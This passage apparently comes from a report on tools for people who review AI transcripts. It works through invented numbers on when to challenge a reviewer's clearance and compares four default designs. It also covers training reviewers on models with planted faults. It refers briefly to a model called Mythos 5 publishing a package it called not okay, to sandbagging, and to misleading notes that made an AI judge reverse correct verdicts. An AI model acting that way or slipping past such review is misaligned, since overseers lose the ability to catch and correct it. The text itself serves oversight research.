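Suppose a tool challenges each clearance by asking the reviewer for the best evidence that it is wrong. Each challenge takes five minutes, and the reviewer catches half of the misses that are challenged. Challenging all 886 clearances takes 74 hours and catches two of the four misses on average. If 89 of the cleared transcripts contain an anomaly the reviewer never explained, and these include three of the four misses, challenging only those 89 takes about seven hours and catches 1.5 misses on average.

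A tool's challenges can also persuade a reviewer to reverse a correct clearance. Gaube and colleagues include this risk in their most demanding standard for oversight, which counts the risks that overseers add as well as those they remove. If the tool caused reversals of 5% of correct clearances, and each took an hour of investigation to put right, every 100 correct clearances would lead to five hours of extra work.

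| | Challenge every clearance | Challenge unexplained anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts challenged | 886 | 89 |
| Misses among them | 4 | 3 |
| Time spent on challenges | 74 hours | 7 hours |
| Misses recovered | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct clearances reversed | 44 | 4 |
| Total time per recovered miss | 59 hours | 8 hours |

The quick test can be turned into a formula that fits this example. A challenge is worthwhile if:

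p × r × M > c + (1 − p) × q × F

Here p is the probability that the clearance is wrong, r is the proportion of misses that a challenge recovers, and M is the value of catching one miss, in hours of work. The time the challenge takes is c, the proportion of correct clearances it reverses is q, and the time needed to fix each of these reversals is F. Delay affects c, the seriousness of an error affects M, and an unfamiliar or troubling case has a higher p.

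For the 89 anomalous transcripts, p is 3/89, and a challenge is justified if catching a miss is worth more than about 8 hours of work. For the other 797 cleared transcripts, p is 1/797 and the threshold is 212 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. Some misses would justify that. An organisation might spend that long to find one more serious failure in a model that is about to get access to its payment systems, but it would have less reason to do so for a model that recommends films.

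The result depends heavily on whether the anomalies are a valid cue. If the 89 transcripts were no more likely to contain misses than any others, they would hold about 0.4 of the four misses, and each recovered miss would again take 59 hours. The selective challenge would then save time only by catching fewer misses. The result would also change if misbehaviour were more common. If 100 transcripts in 1,000 were bad and the reviewer still caught 80%, challenging every clearance would take about 11 hours per recovered miss, which many organisations could accept.

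Even if an AI agent carried out the challenges and they took none of the reviewer's time, the general challenge's 44 mistaken reversals would still take up 22 hours for each recovered miss, compared with about three hours for the selective challenge. The reversal rate could also be much higher than 5%. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, misleading notes made one AI judge reverse 18% of its correct verdicts. At a 20% reversal rate, each recovered miss would take about 125 hours with the general challenge and 16 hours with the selective one.

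The tool should challenge flags too. The reviewer flagged 114 transcripts, and 98 of those flags were wrong. If five-minute challenges removed half the false flags and 5% of the correct ones, 9.5 hours of work would clear 49 harmless transcripts but lose 0.8 correct flags on average. This is worthwhile if investigators have little time, but it shifts the errors towards excusing misbehaviour. A tool that challenged only flags would leave all four original misses uncorrected and probably add another.

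A reviewer with 15 seconds for each answer, like the graders Faas and colleagues observed, doesn't have time for a five-minute challenge. Such a reviewer should be able to pass a troubling case to someone who has the time.

### Four positions

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what a tool should do by default, because they disagree about p and how well anyone can estimate it.

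Naturalistic researchers tend to favour tools that support recognition. In the example, 882 of the 886 clearances were correct, so a challenge nearly always interrupts someone who is right. A better display that raised the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 90% would find two extra cases, as many as 74 hours of challenges would, with less disruption. The Navy's track profile suggests that such gains are possible. But Navy officers and nurses had cues of known value, while the cues that transcript reviewers use may be whatever the last model happened to reveal. If so, highlighting them would lead reviewers to the wrong conclusion faster.

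An oversight tool needs some check that reviewers can't skip when they feel sure, because people can't tell from how sure they feel whether a judgment is skilled. Kahneman and Klein add that people who succeed by chance often come to believe they have skill. A check that reviewers can skip when they feel sure will therefore miss the cases where they are confidently wrong. Others would go further and counter intuition by requiring a search for contrary evidence in every important case, but this argument doesn't show that such a search is necessary. Compulsory use of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses did not make analysts more accurate in trials, and an organisation that adopts a universal procedure also has to spend time on it for all 886 clearances.

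A third group would let statistical rules make the judgment. Kahneman and Klein think formulas suit loan approval, partly because few borrowers default, which makes defaults hard to predict. Serious misbehaviour is rare too, and a formula can score hundreds of millions of transcripts consistently. However, lenders eventually learn who failed to repay, whereas builders of a rule for AI transcripts have few confirmed outcomes to fit it to. The next model may also behave differently from the last, while borrowers don't all change at once. A rule based on mentions of cheating would have failed during Google's training run. Rules therefore seem better suited to choosing which transcripts people read than to interpreting them.

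The remaining position is that the tool should switch by condition, supporting recognition where tests have shown that the cues are valid and the overseer is skilled, and challenging it where the quick test is met. This makes the best use of a reviewer's time, as the 89 anomalous cases show. It also explains why the other positions seem right to the people who hold them, since those who have studied fire commanders have seen recognition succeed and those who have compared clinicians with formulas have seen it fail.

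The main objection to switching is that somebody has to notice the condition, and overseers who have explained an anomaly away no longer see it as one. Joe, the trainee pilot, had a reason for each wrong landmark and would have told a tool that nothing was troubling him. The July reviewers quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package was not okay, but they thought their verdict already accounted for it. A tool that relies on overseers to say when they are puzzled will not prompt them when they most need it.

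Designers can reduce this problem by setting in advance when the tool presents contrary evidence, rather than leaving that choice to the overseer. The tool could ask reviewers to mark anything surprising as they read, before they reach a verdict, and then show them every mark that the verdict does not explain. It could also issue a challenge whenever a statistical rule and the reviewer disagree, the model is new, or the verdict relies on the model's statements about its beliefs. The last of these conditions would have triggered a challenge to the July verdict. These triggers will also miss some cases, so the organisation needs a way to find out how many.

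Of the four, switching by condition is the most persuasive for audits, where cases differ greatly in difficulty and cost. The evidence for it is indirect, since the Army trial did not evaluate the quick test and the worked example uses invented numbers. An organisation that doesn't know which cues are valid, or how often its reviewers are right, can't switch sensibly either, because it would be guessing at p.

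### Practice with known answers

Checking a random sample of clearances is a slow way to measure misses when misses are rare. Among the 797 transcripts without an anomaly, only one was a miss. If the organisation challenged a random 40 of them in each batch of 1,000 transcripts, and challenging a miss had a 50% chance of revealing it, the organisation would find one miss about every 40 batches.

Reviewers can get answers much faster with models that have known faults. AuditBench's 56 models have planted behaviours, and researchers can generate as many transcripts from them as they need. A reviewer would read a transcript, record a verdict and the cue that led to it, and immediately learn the answer. This would correct the lopsided feedback in the worked example, where a reviewer might hear about 98 false alarms but never about the four misses.

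Military training shows why it helps to know the correct answer. In a tactical decision game, officers read about a situation and draft orders, and experts then debate the best response. *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool* (Biggs and Anderson, 2025) notes that the assessment is often qualitative, which makes structured feedback and scoring difficult. A panel of AI auditors could easily have similar trouble agreeing on whether a transcript shows sandbagging. If researchers planted the behaviour and confirmed that it appears in the transcript, the panel can focus on which cues the reviewer missed.

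Scores should cover confidence as well as accuracy. *Measuring the Meta and Cognitive abilities of Air Defence* (2017) proposes doing this for air defence operators by having them work through realistic scenarios and comparing how sure they were with how often they were right. The Brier score is a simple way to combine the two. It squares the difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose a reviewer is right on 28 of 40 practice transcripts. Their average score would be 0.25 if they had said "90% sure" each time, but 0.21 if they had said "70% sure". The reviewer therefore scores better by admitting doubt, and the tool can use the results to set how much weight to give their confidence on that kind of question.

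Ross, Phillips and colleagues (2005) argue in *Creating Expertise* that trainers should match each training need to a suitable technology instead of using high-end simulators for everything. Trainees can probably learn to spot cues from stored transcripts, but to learn which experiment to run next, they need a live model they can question and rerun. Trainers should also measure more than the final verdict. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson examined how active-duty Navy officers reasoned, how accurately they assessed the situation and whether they acted appropriately, and all three measures apply to auditors.

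Reviewers could learn to recognise planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. They could then do well on practice cases but perform badly on real ones, while being more confident than before. The practice set should therefore include real incidents that later evidence has largely settled, such as the Mythos 5 run. It should also include many harmless transcripts with odd features, because a reviewer who sees misbehaviour in half the practice cases will expect it too often at work.

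Organisations can also mix known failures into reviewers' ordinary work to estimate what share of failures they miss. The estimate needs a fair number of cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted failures, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. Using naturally occurring failures would take far longer. If 20 in 1,000 transcripts contain a failure, the organisation would need 5,000 transcripts to get 100 failures, and it would still have to find the ones its reviewers had missed.

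Researchers should repeat the exercise with each important new model, planting the same kinds of fault. If reviewers caught 80% of planted failures in the old model but only 60% in the new one, the cues they rely on are probably less valid for the new model. The organisation could then lower the threshold at which its tool challenges a clearance, and raise it again once reviewers have learned which cues indicate failure in the new model.
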